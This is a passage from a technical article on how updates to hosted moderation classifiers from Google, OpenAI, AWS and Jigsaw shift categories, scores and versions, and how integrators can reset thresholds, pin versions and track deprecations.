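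| `jailbreak` | The prompt, as an attempt to get round the safety filters |
| `prohibited_content` | The prompt, for prohibited content |
| `blocklist` | The prompt, because of a blocklist |

If the homework service switched interfaces and kept its old rule for `SAFETY`, the rule would never trigger. Google would still withhold the harmful answer, but the service would treat the block as an ordinary error. It might tell the student that something had gone wrong, or pass the message to a backup model with no filter. The engineers would see the count of safety blocks drop to zero and the number of failed requests rise.

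The status code alone can't identify a block, because Cursor's users also got a 400 error when one of their settings was invalid. The policy layer has to read the code inside the error and treat these four codes as moderation results rather than failures. It has to look for the code in a list of errors when a task runs in the background, and in an error event when the answer is streamed.

Google's example of a `safety` error doesn't name the harm category either. An integrator that used to send harassment to a reviewer and block sexual content would need another way to tell the two apart.

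### Setting every category

An integrator should set every category explicitly, including those it wants to leave off, and check the settings at each model change. For the newer Gemini interface, the homework service might send:

```
safety_settings = [
    {"type": "sexually_explicit", "threshold": "block_low_and_above"},
    {"type": "harassment",        "threshold": "block_medium_and_above"},
    {"type": "hate_speech",       "threshold": "block_medium_and_above"},
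    {"type": "dangerous_content", "threshold": "block_medium_and_above"},
    {"type": "jailbreak",         "threshold": "block_medium_and_above"},
]
```

These thresholds are only a starting point, since a strict filter for sexual content might block biology homework. In the older interface, the integrator should also avoid `HARM_BLOCK_THRESHOLD_UNSPECIFIED`, which looks like an explicit setting but applies Google's default.

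Explicit settings don't guarantee the same results from a new model. A developer in the thread *Safety Settings not being applied correctly* had set every threshold to `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`. The `-001` model stopped on a message containing strong swearing and a threat to kill, and rated it high for harassment and dangerous content. With the same code and message, the `-002` model rated it low for harassment and negligible for dangerous content. This is one developer's report, but it fits Google Cloud's explanation that the filters have no version numbers of their own. Google doesn't update the filter for a released model, but it may change the filter for a future one.

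Changing models can therefore change the filters, even when Google initiates the change. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google announced that it was automatically sending requests for `gemini-3.5-flash` to `gemini-3.6-flash`. At each change, the service should compare its settings with the provider's current list of categories, then send a few test messages through the interface the application uses. It should confirm that the filters block what they should and that it still receives any scores its own rules need. Storing the settings with each result also lets staff tell later whether a score is blank because the filter was off.

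Sending a setting for every category can cause an outage if Google stops accepting one of them. The service should then hold the request and alert a developer. If it automatically retried without the settings, the request would probably succeed, but with every adjustable filter off.

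## When the category stays the same but its scores move

When a developer switched from Gemini's `-001` model to `-002`, one test message got a lower harassment rating under the same settings. OpenAI warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. How to recalibrate them depends on what the scores mean.

### What a score can mean

Scores are calibrated probabilities if they match how often content belongs in the category. If 200 messages each score about 0.8 for violence, about 160 of them should be violent. An integrator can test this by labelling a few hundred messages and counting how many are violent.

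Some scores only rank messages. A message that scores 0.8 for violence is more likely to be violent than one that scores 0.6, but neither score means anything on its own. The area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenAI publishes for each category, measures only this ranking. If OpenAI replaced every score with its square, the ranking and the published figures would stay the same, but a message that used to score 0.85 would score 0.72 and fall below a threshold of 0.8. A new model can therefore match the old one's published figures and still make a customer's thresholds stop working as intended.

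Other scores measure severity. AWS's *Score definitions* covers the safety checks in Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models. Their severity score measures how strongly content matches a harm category, rather than how sure the model is. The score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 have the same effect, but changing "at least 0.8" to "above 0.8" excludes content scored 0.8. For personal information, Bedrock returns a confidence score instead. Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language v2 API* lists two text moderation models. The default returns only confidence, and the newer one adds severity for some categories.

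A higher confidence score does not reliably indicate more severe content. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) applied cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to OpenAI's self-harm scores to sort texts into four levels of suicide risk, from indicator to attempt. The levels overlapped, and no fixed threshold cleanly separated neighbouring ones. The homework service can use these scores to decide whether to show a crisis message, but they are a poor guide to which student a reviewer should help first.

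OpenAI has changed how it describes the meaning of its moderation scores. The forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes earlier documentation, which said the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model's scores represented probabilities more accurately and would be "significantly more consistent" across future models. In June 2026, it still described the September 2024 version as its moderation model, so customers could not yet check whether scores stay consistent from one model to the next.

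Calibration also depends on the mix of content. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity, or odds of 7 to 3, in the half-toxic dataset behind Perspective's scores. In a comment section where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same score would mean odds 99 times lower, or a chance of about 2.3%. This assumes that toxic comments are similar in both places, and that harmless ones are too.

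Even two perfectly calibrated versions of a moderation model can catch different numbers of harmful messages at the same threshold. Suppose each scores the same 100 messages, 50 of them harmful. The old version scores every message 0.5. The new version scores 50 messages 0.9, of which 45 are harmful, and scores the other 50 messages 0.1, of which 5 are harmful. Both are calibrated because the share of harmful messages at each score equals that score. At a threshold of 0.8, the old version catches none of the harmful messages and the new version catches 45.

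| Version | Score | Messages with that score | Harmful messages among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 50 | 40 |
| Old | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| New | 0.95 | 40 | 38 |
| New | 0.60 | 15 | 9 |
| New | 0.07 | 45 | 3 |

The new version separates harmful from harmless messages better, but a rule that acts at 0.8 or above now catches 38 harmful messages instead of 40. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch 47 but would flag 55 messages rather than 50.

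A threshold chosen by weighing the harm of missed messages against the harm of wrongly held ones can still work after such a change. If holding a message is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5%, then 0.05 is the right threshold for any version whose scores are calibrated on the service's own traffic. Most integrators probably try a few values instead and keep one that gives sensible results.

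### What happened when researchers rescored the same text

Perspective provides the clearest evidence of how far moderation scores can move. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether language models produce abusive text. The dataset's creators had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They split each sentence into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation, then scored both parts.

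The published scores date from before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective in February 2023 and counted any text that scored above 0.5 as toxic.

| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring at least 0.75 | About 25,000 | 5,228 |
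| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | About 25,000 | 48,600 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the counts in their table give 46%.

Many of the largest changes were corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also gave high scores to several run-together or misspelled obscenities that the older one had missed. The newer version looks better on these examples, but an integrator with a fixed threshold would still have had to recheck that threshold.

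The fall would probably have been smaller in an ordinary comment section. A quarter of the sentences were chosen because the old version had scored them very highly, so an unusually large share were that version's false alarms. Still, a newspaper that held comments scoring above 0.5 for review could have seen its queue shrink and wrongly concluded that its readers had become politer.

Perspective's other scores moved too, by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far each set of scores would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.189 for threats, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation. An integrator that adjusted all its thresholds by the change in toxicity would have corrected too little for threats.

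The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had tested 37 models by having every model write five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from the collection. It scored each model's text when the model joined and kept the result. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved text in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. Results changed for 13 models on HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of continuations that counted as toxic. This moved 24 models in the ranking, which lists the least toxic model first. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` rose from 35th to 23rd place, although its text had not changed.

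Combining old and new scores causes a further error. Researchers often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they rescore the continuations but keep the old prompt scores, the "toxic" group still includes prompts that the new version scores as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made language models look less toxic than they did when everything was rescored. The homework service would make a similar mistake if it used old scores to identify a high-risk group of students and then tracked that group with new scores.

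Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the changes. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but said it couldn't announce all of them and that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of each score and to rescore old text before comparing it with new text. Perspective's users won't be able to rescore text after the service closes.

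### How other commercial services changed

Much of the other evidence concerns services that label ordinary photographs or recognise speech. Like moderation APIs, these services take an item from a customer and return a label and a confidence score.

In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues tracked the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They used 30 of their own photographs, 1,650 from their research group's personal collections and 5,000 from a public dataset, and sent the two larger sets to the services about every eight days. They don't say which company each result belongs to. At one service, the top label changed for 16.19% of the 1,650 images and 5.85% of the 5,000.

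When the top label stayed the same, its confidence barely changed. The service with those label changes altered the confidence for 59% of the 1,650 images, but only by about one ten-millionth on average, which Cummaudo and colleagues attribute to noise. An integrator who tracked only the confidence of unchanged labels would have missed the label changes.

Cummaudo and colleagues found that the companies did not tell developers about these changes, and that the web addresses for requests stayed the same while the answers changed. Two of the services suddenly changed the capitalisation of their labels. The documentation also didn't explain that several labels could tie for the highest confidence, as they did at one service for 57% of the 1,650 images. Another service returned labels such as "microwave oven" and "sky" for a single white pixel, with confidence between 51% and 95%. Cummaudo and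 colleagues recommend that providers let developers request the model as it stood on a particular date, and that developers avoid these services in safety-critical systems.

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,761,417 results from commercial services between 2020 and 2022, for tasks including speech recognition, sentiment analysis and image labelling. It compared 63 pairs of a service and a test dataset, and performance changed in more than 60% of them. Accuracy alone often hid the extent of the change.

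| Service and task | Accuracy in 2020 and 2021 | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, spoken digits | 74.7%, then 78.0% | 20.6% of its answers |
| Microsoft, spoken digits | 82.7%, then 81.1% | Average confidence rose by 31.7 percentage points where the answer stayed the same |
| Amazon, sentiment of film reviews | 79.1%, then 78.0% | About one answer in ten |
| Baidu, sentiment of film reviews | 51.6%, then 51.6% | Nothing |

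Confidence scores from Microsoft's service rose sharply while its accuracy fell slightly. A company that had staff review low-confidence recordings would have sent them fewer just as mistakes became more common. Chen and colleagues warn that such a company must adjust its confidence threshold to keep its performance and its staff's workload steady. Stable results aren't necessarily accurate either, since Baidu's didn't change but were barely better than chance.

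Average confidence can also rise because a service stops returning uncertain labels. When Everypixel, an image-labelling company, updated its service, confidence rose on all three test datasets while accuracy fell, by more than 20 percentage points on one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the update removed correct labels with low confidence. If a moderation provider removed such labels for borderline violence, the average violence score on a dashboard would rise while the service caught less violence.

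An overall improvement may not reach everyone. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags* (2022), Barlas, Krahn and colleagues repeated tests from three years earlier of how image services describe people. The services used gender-related labels more accurately overall than before, but still made more errors on images of Black people.

More recent evidence about OpenAI's moderation endpoint is reassuring. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent it the same 3,121 fixed versions of Wikipedia pages every week in the summer of 2025. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages and did not change between public updates.

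The same paper lists 92 pages for which the endpoint's results were inconsistent over time. This may be because the data include an older OpenAI moderation model, whose results Dai and colleagues dated to July 2024. If so, the inconsistency came from a change of model, not an unannounced update.

The language models were less stable than the moderation endpoint. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one group of Israel-related pages rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, without an announcement. An integrator that relied on the model's refusals for safety would have been more exposed to change than one that used the endpoint.

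But some variation is random. When Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 a page about anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times, although it had not refused the page in the regular checks. So a single changed answer is weak evidence of an update. Repeating the request shows whether the model has changed or the item was always close to the boundary.

### When a better model makes new mistakes

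A negative flip is an item that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested items that are negative flips.

Suppose the homework service has 1,000 messages that staff have confirmed as harmful. The old model catches 850 of them and the new one catches 900, but the new one misses 40 that the old one caught.

| | New model catches it | New model misses it | Total |
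|---|---|---|---|
| Old model caught it | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old model missed it | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 harmful messages, the old model caught 850 and the new one catches 900, so recall, the share of harmful items that a classifier catches, has risen from 85% to 90%. But the new model misses 40 messages that the old one caught, a negative flip rate of 4%. The totals would fit any number of negative flips from 0 to 100, so the service can find the 40 only by comparing the two models message by message. It needs the old model's result for each message, either from its records or from running both versions.

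The 40 messages may have something in common. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 concern eating disorders, and the old model caught 45 of these. If all 40 negative flips are in this group and the new model catches none that the old one missed, it catches only five. Recall for eating disorders then falls from 90% to 10%, even though the overall figure improves and the provider can truthfully say the new model is better.

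Negative flips can happen without any change in the provider's policy or training data. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these disagreements were negative flips, replacing one model with the other would introduce new mistakes on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Replacing a far older model with a much better one still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

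Retraining can add to the problem. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it adapts to new policies and threats. If a provider retrains its classifier on new slang for drugs, the classifier might get worse at detecting older slang for self-harm.

Providers can reduce these losses during training. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to items the old one had classified correctly. In one test, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A moderation provider could reasonably accept that trade, since customers have already built rules around what the old model catches. Integrators can't retrain a hosted model, but they can ask the provider for its negative flip rate as well as its accuracy.

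While both versions are available, the service could also act when either one flags a message. It would then catch 940 of the 1,000 harmful messages, but it would act on the false alarms from both versions.

### Two ways to reset a threshold

Suppose the homework service sends a reviewer every message that scores 0.80 or more for violence. Before adopting a new version, its engineers run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 messages from one week. They also run both versions on 400 older messages, mainly threats, that staff confirmed needed action.

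| Version and threshold | Messages flagged in the week | Confirmed cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.80 | 2,000 | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| New version, 0.80 | 1,100 | 288 of 400 (72%) |
| New version, 0.70 | 2,000 | 324 of 400 (81%) |
| New version, 0.62 | 2,600 | 340 of 400 (85%) |

If nobody changes the threshold, the reviewers' queue shrinks by almost half and the service misses 52 more of the confirmed cases. Reviewers are unlikely to complain about a shorter queue, so the service might not notice the missed cases for some time.

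One way to reset the threshold is to flag the same share of traffic as the old version did. The engineers sort the week's messages by new score and set the threshold at the score of the 2,000th message, which is 0.70. This takes an afternoon and requires no labels. The reviewers get the same amount of work as before, but the service catches 16 fewer of the 400 confirmed cases.

The other way is to match recall on labelled items. The engineers sort the 400 confirmed cases by their new scores, from highest to lowest, and use the 340th score, 0.62, as the new threshold. The service catches as many cases as before, but reviewers now have 600 more messages to check each week.

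At the earlier cost of £2 per held message, the extra reviews cost £1,200 a week. If an ordinary week contains 500 real cases, raising recall from 81% to 85% catches 20 more, at £60 each. Matching recall is then worthwhile if a missed case costs more than £60. The service had put that cost at £500 for blackmail or self-harm.

Matching the share of messages flagged keeps the review queue the same size, but it doesn't ensure safety, because it ignores which messages are flagged. A classifier that scored messages at random could also flag 2% of traffic, but it would catch only about eight of the 400 confirmed cases.

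The method can also go wrong when traffic changes. Suppose a violent incident at a school doubles the number of threats, and the engineers choose a threshold for the new version that week. Keeping the share of flagged messages at 2% would raise the threshold just when more students needed attention. Running both versions on the same messages avoids this, because the old version would also flag more messages that week.

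Matching recall requires enough labelled messages. With 400 confirmed cases, a measured recall of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. With 40, the margin is about 11 points, so a serious loss of recall could be mistaken for random variation. Cases of rare harms are especially hard to collect. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of user prompts, and at that rate staff would need to read about a million random messages to find 400 cases.

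The engineers should add cases from other sources, such as reports from teachers and messages that only the new version flags, to the cases that the old version flagged. Using only the old version's flagged cases would be quicker but misleading, because its recall on them would be 100% by construction. The new version could only match that or look worse, and the comparison would leave out any harm that only the new version caught.

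The engineers should also set thresholds separately for each category and check the results in each language. Chen and colleagues found that Amazon's confidence in its sentiment results moved in opposite directions for English and Chinese reviews, so one adjustment could not have suited both. OpenAI reported that its 2024 model scored 42% better than its predecessor across 40 languages, but 6.4 times better in Telugu. An integrator that had set a very low threshold for Telugu to make up for weak detection might have flagged far too much after the upgrade.

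Neither method prevents negative flips. The old version at 0.80 and the new one at 0.62 both catch 340 of the 400 confirmed cases, but not necessarily the same 340. Lowering the threshold further recovers messages that the new version narrowly misses, but *ELODI* (2022) notes that negative flips typically include the new model's high-confidence mistakes as well as borderline ones. If a real threat fell from 0.87 to 0.01, as the sentence about the football club did, a threshold low enough to catch it would flag far too many harmless messages. The service would need a separate rule or a second classifier to catch such threats.

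## Version names, notice periods and shutdowns

Engineers need to know which version of a classifier produced each result before they can compare two versions or reset a threshold when switching between them. The model is only one of five things that can change separately.

| What can change | Example | What to store with each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Category definitions | An integrator swaps Meta's short description of S2 for the longer one and keeps the same Llama Guard model | A dated copy of the definitions |
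| Model | Google moves `gemini-1.5-flash` to a new version | The model version in the response |
| Response format | Google's newer interface reports a blocked answer as an error | The interface and its version |
| Client library | AWS's Ruby library gains fields that the service doesn't fill yet | The library's version number |
| The integrator's own rules | An engineer lowers a threshold from 0.80 to 0.62 | The version number of the rules |

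Suppose the homework service installs a new client library on Monday, and OpenAI moves an alias to a new model on Wednesday. By Friday, the daily count of crisis messages has fallen from 70 to 30. If the record of each decision includes all five versions, staff can see that the count was still about 70 on Tuesday, with the new library and the old model, so the model is the likelier cause. Without those records, they might well undo the library upgrade and see no improvement. If both changes had happened on the same day, the records couldn't show which one caused the drop, so it helps to upgrade one thing at a time.

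Storing five versions takes little space. The service can keep each combination as one row in a separate table and store only the row's number with each decision.

OpenAI returns a `model` field with the model that produced the result, and Rekognition returns a `ModerationModelVersion`. Category definitions are harder to track because they are usually on a web page that the provider can edit at any time. OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers is more useful as a record because it lists all thirteen definitions under the name of one dated model.

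### Aliases, pins and requests that name no model

OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists both the alias `omni-moderation-latest` and the pin `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`. OpenAI says such pins keep a model's behaviour consistent. Hartmann and colleagues therefore give an incomplete description when they criticise the moderation endpoint for offering "a single omni-moderation-latest alias behind which the model may change". The alias currently points to the pinned version, so the two names will differ only when OpenAI releases another model.

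Part of the criticism still holds. There is only one dated version, so customers can't go back to an earlier one or try a later one. The examples in OpenAI's guide all use the alias, so a developer who copies them will get the next model automatically. Pinning a version also works only as long as OpenAI keeps running the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers for new projects, because users can keep their own copy.

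OpenAI's older text-only moderation models had the aliases `text-moderation-latest` and `text-moderation-stable`. In the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed*, a developer quoted an email from OpenAI saying that `latest` would change the next day, 25 August, and that customers who preferred a static version should switch to `stable`. The developer had never specified a model and asked whether the change would affect them. Another user thought it wouldn't, but OpenAI's default was at one stage `text-moderation-latest`. If it still was, the developer's application would have changed with one day's notice.

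Leaving out the model name can also keep an application on an old version. In *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a developer sent the question "Which artist could help with a murder?" without naming a model. `text-moderation-007` handled the request and didn't flag the question, though the developer thought it should have. The response included the model's name, so an integrator who stored that field could have found every decision the older model made.

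Even the `latest` alias covered only one family of models. According to OpenAI's *text-moderation* page, both `latest` and `stable` eventually pointed to `text-moderation-007`. OpenAI announced on 28 April 2025 that it would shut down all three names, and did so on 27 October, according to its *Deprecations* page. The replacement had been available for 13 months by the shutdown, but OpenAI never pointed the old alias to it. An integrator who had chosen `latest` to avoid maintenance still had to edit the code or lose moderation.

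OpenAI's technical reference still lists `text-moderation-latest` and `text-moderation-stable` as model names more than a year after the shutdown. Code that uses them can pass a check against the reference even though OpenAI no longer serves the models. If the policy layer fails open, it will then let everything through.

Pinning a version seems better for a service with carefully set thresholds, provided somebody is responsible for replacing the pin. Engineers can also send a sample of traffic to the alias and compare the results before they move the pin. They should check that the `model` field in the responses to these requests contains a dated name. If it contains only the alias, they will have to look up and record which version the alias pointed to that day.

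### How much notice customers get

Providers have given customers very different amounts of time to prepare for a new default model.

| Change | Time to test before the default changed | Access to the old model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google SafeSearch, February 2020 | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's `text-moderation-latest`, 25 August | One day's notice | `text-moderation-stable` stayed the same |
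| Rekognition images, February 2024 | None stated | None stated |
| Rekognition video, 2024 | Until 13 May | Until 10 June, on request |
| Google SafeSearch, December 2024 | 90 days | 90 days |

AWS announced its new image model on 1 February 2024 and made it available everywhere the same day. It had released an earlier update to image and video moderation the same way, as AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images and videos* (2023) shows.

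AWS gave video customers more help with version 7. According to AWS, they could test it with a private client library while their accounts stayed on version 6.1. AWS would move their accounts to version 7 automatically from 13 May unless they asked for an extension by 30 April. A customer who discovered on 1 May that the "Explicit Nudity" filter would stop matching was too late to ask for an extension and had 12 days to rewrite the filter.

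Because AWS made the move account by account, a company with separate accounts for testing and live traffic could have tested its rules on one version and moderated its users' videos with the other.

The developer who reported mismatched labels on GitHub was using the service during this transition. The newest Ruby library had fields for version 7, but four of them came back empty, including the label's level in the hierarchy. The developer found documentation that matched the results only in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. AWS's support team said the new version would become the default on 24 May, eleven days after the published date.

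An integrator can prepare for an uncertain date by choosing its rules according to the version in each response. AWS's *GetContentModeration* reference shows that customers can't select a version when they request video results, but AWS does return the version it used:

```
rules_by_version = {"6.1": OLD_RULES, "7.0": NEW_RULES}

version = response["ModerationModelVersion"]
if version in rules_by_version:
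    apply(rules_by_version[version], response)
else:
    hold_and_alert(response)
```

With both sets of rules installed in advance, the day AWS moves the account no longer matters. The engineers should copy the version text from a real response, because the program needs an exact match and AWS's instructions use both "7" and "7.0".

Google offered a longer overlap for SafeSearch, the part of its Vision service that checks images for adult and other unsafe content. According to the 19 December 2024 entry in Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*, the old and new models would both be available for 90 days. The new one would then become the default, and customers could keep using the old one for another 90 days by requesting `builtin/legacy`. Customers who read the notes and made that request would have about six months in all, while those who did nothing would move to the new model after the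 first 90 days.

The same notes show why recording the date of a decision can't replace recording the model's version. On 2 May 2022, Google upgraded its model for reading text in images. Three days later, it switched `builtin/stable` back to the original model because of a bug, then completed the upgrade on 20 May. A company that knew only that it had processed an image in May with the stable model couldn't tell which model had read it.

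Providers can extend an overlap between versions if customers need more time. In 2020, Google moved the end of access to an older text-reading model from 30 June to 15 November after customers asked for longer. In October 2021, it warned customers that another upgrade would change the distribution of confidence scores. Customers who use thresholds need this warning, and a promise of "improved quality" doesn't provide it.

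OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but says previews may get only two weeks. It makes an exception for urgent safety or compliance concerns. These periods cover retirement, not updates to an alias. They may not be firm, since OpenAI gave three months' notice for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in October 2026 without explaining why they got less than six. OpenAI has not announced a shutdown date for its moderation model, which it built on GPT-4o.

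An integrator can check for shutdown dates automatically. OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field, so a nightly program could look up the model version the service is pinned to and alert an engineer when a date appears.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw gave Perspective's customers about a year's notice that it was closing the service. On 8 January 2026, qixils (2026) copied Jigsaw's email announcing this to customers into *Add Perspective API*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day and rules out direct migration support. Jigsaw said it was closing the service because AI had advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind had fallen.

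Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for larger quotas in February, an earlier deadline that was easier to miss. Suppose a newspaper wants Perspective scores for 50 million archived comments to compare with a new classifier's scores. At ten requests a second, it can score about 860,000 comments a day, so the job would take nearly two months. If the newspaper starts in December, it won't finish in time, and it can no longer request a higher limit.

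Some people learned of the closure by chance. One forum owner noticed it while switching off the Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse, according to the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Discourse's staff said they had been contacting customers and suggested using language models instead. Mapping Perspective's scores to a replacement's categories is a separate task.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 were general critiques. Among the rest, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers or benchmarks, and 140 used it as a measuring tool:

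| Use of Perspective as a tool | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing language models or their prompts | 61 |
| Studying online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |

Jigsaw retrained the model without version pins or a changelog. Researchers could detect the effect by scoring old text again, but nobody will be able to do that after 31 December, and results that depend on Perspective will be impossible to reproduce.

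To preserve some evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains scores, record identifiers and query details, but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Some texts may have disappeared from the platforms that hosted them.

An integrator could run a new classifier on these public texts and compare its results with Perspective's even after the closure. The texts may differ greatly from the comments on its own site, so it should also score a sample of its own comments with Perspective before the end of December, and store the date and thresholds with the scores. Some differences will come from the input rather than the model. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that wasn't in Jigsaw's documentation, so a classifier that processes the whole comment may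 find abuse after that point.

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric, and pin a version that others can cite |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
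| Uncertainty | Base scores on how far people agree, rather than on the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Test every language and report the results separately |
| Independence | Stay open-source and separate from vendors and from the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the model, training data and labelling scheme to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
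| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the fixes |
| Sustainability | Spread funding so that one funder's departure can't end the service |

For integrators, the first and last requirements matter most. Pinning a version would have stopped the silent changes but not the closure. Services can outlive their owner's involvement: Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. But Hartmann and colleagues haven't tested or costed a successor to Perspective, and they acknowledge that no lasting funding model exists. They also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and annotation guidelines, which would cost the company little and let others examine what the old scores meant.

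### The case for and against silent updates

Providers have good reasons to update quickly. People invent new slurs and coded language to get past filters, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that this justified retraining Perspective. If the homework service stayed pinned to a two-year-old version, it could miss this year's slang for self-harm. A detailed announcement might also help people evade the filter.

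Keeping old versions running also costs money. If a provider releases a version every *R* months and keeps each old one for *K* months after its replacement, it runs an average of *K*/*R* old versions beside the current one. With yearly releases and a six-month overlap, it runs one old version for half of each year. With monthly releases and the same overlap, it runs six old versions at a time.

Customers need to know whether a change in their results came from their users or from the classifier. They also need time to reset thresholds before a new model starts making decisions about real people.

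These needs conflict less than they seem to. A provider can move the alias to a better model as soon as it is ready and let applications pin the previous version for 90 days. It can announce that the model changed, and in which categories, without listing the new slurs. If it retrains every month, it could offer a pin only for every third or sixth version. The cost of keeping old versions is a reason to limit their number, but providers should still publish a changelog.

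### Which changes should count as breaking

Software developers call a change "breaking" if it can stop existing code from working. By that standard, OpenAI's September 2024 update was "backwards compatible". Moderation providers should use a stricter test and treat a change as breaking if a customer's rule could stop acting, or act on different content, while the customer's code stays the same.

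Applied literally, this test would cover almost every retrained model, and customers would soon ignore the warnings. A workable policy could distinguish between changes like this:

| Change | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Removing, renaming, splitting, merging or moving a category, or reusing its code | Breaking: release a new version and keep the old one during an overlap |
| Redefining a category | Breaking: give the category a new name as well |
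| Changing a default setting or the scale of the scores | Breaking |
| Retraining the model with the same definitions | New model version; breaking if too many results change on a fixed test set |
| Adding a category | Advance notice, because the overall flag will cover more content |
| Clarifying a definition without changing how annotators apply it | A dated entry in the changelog |

When a provider retrains a model, it should count changed results item by item. Suppose it treats an update as breaking if more than 1% of results change in any category. The old and new models each flag 500 of 10,000 test items for violence, but only 430 of those items are the same. The new model has dropped 70 items and added 70 others, so 1.4% of the results have changed and the update is breaking, even though the totals match.

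New categories are the hardest case. The provider could leave a new category out of the overall flag until each customer opts in, but many customers would never opt in and would miss the protection. Customers who rely on the overall flag already let the provider choose which harms it covers, so advance notice is probably enough for them.

The version name should also show what kind of change was made. AWS's move from 6.1 to 7 at least suggests a large change, whereas a dated name such as `omni-moderation-2024-09-26` shows only the model's age. Hartmann and colleagues point to a better example in EleutherAI's evaluation harness, open-source software for testing language models. Each test has its own version number, which contributors must raise after a breaking change. They must also record the date and describe the change.

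### Deprecation and Sunset headers

Providers can also send warnings with the responses themselves. HTTP responses include headers, short lines of information that accompany the content. Dalal and Wilde (2025), in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field*, define a header that gives the date from which a provider discourages further use of a web resource. A second header, `Sunset`, gives the date when the resource is due to stop working. For Perspective, the headers could look like this:

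```
Deprecation: @1767830400
Sunset: Thu, 31 Dec 2026 23:59:59 GMT
Link: </closure-guide>; rel="deprecation"
```

The first line gives 8 January 2026 in seconds since the start of 1970. `Sunset` uses an older date format, and its date must not be earlier than the deprecation date. The link leads to more information, such as a migration guide. None of these lines changes how the service behaves, and Dalal and Wilde describe the deprecation date as a hint rather than a guarantee.

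The headers help only if the integrator's program reads them. The homework service could log them with each response and alert an engineer when the sunset date is less than 90 days away. The alert would reach the team even if the manager who received the email had left.

Deprecation headers suit a whole service better than a single model. A header applies to the web address that returned it, and every OpenAI moderation model in the ordinary endpoint shares one address, so a warning about one model could look like a warning about the endpoint. OpenAI's `shutdown_date` avoids this because it belongs to a particular model.

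Neither method works when a provider narrows its definition of `hate`, because nothing is shutting down. To signal such changes, a provider could include a taxonomy version in every response and update it whenever it adds, removes or redefines a category. The homework service could then hold the first flagged messages under an unfamiliar version and alert an engineer, even if there were no new category names.

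## Mapping old categories to new ones and keeping records comparable

If providers included a taxonomy version in every response, engineers could see when the categories had changed. They would still have to work out which new category should trigger each old rule, and whether this month's count of violent messages can be compared with last year's.

### An internal taxonomy

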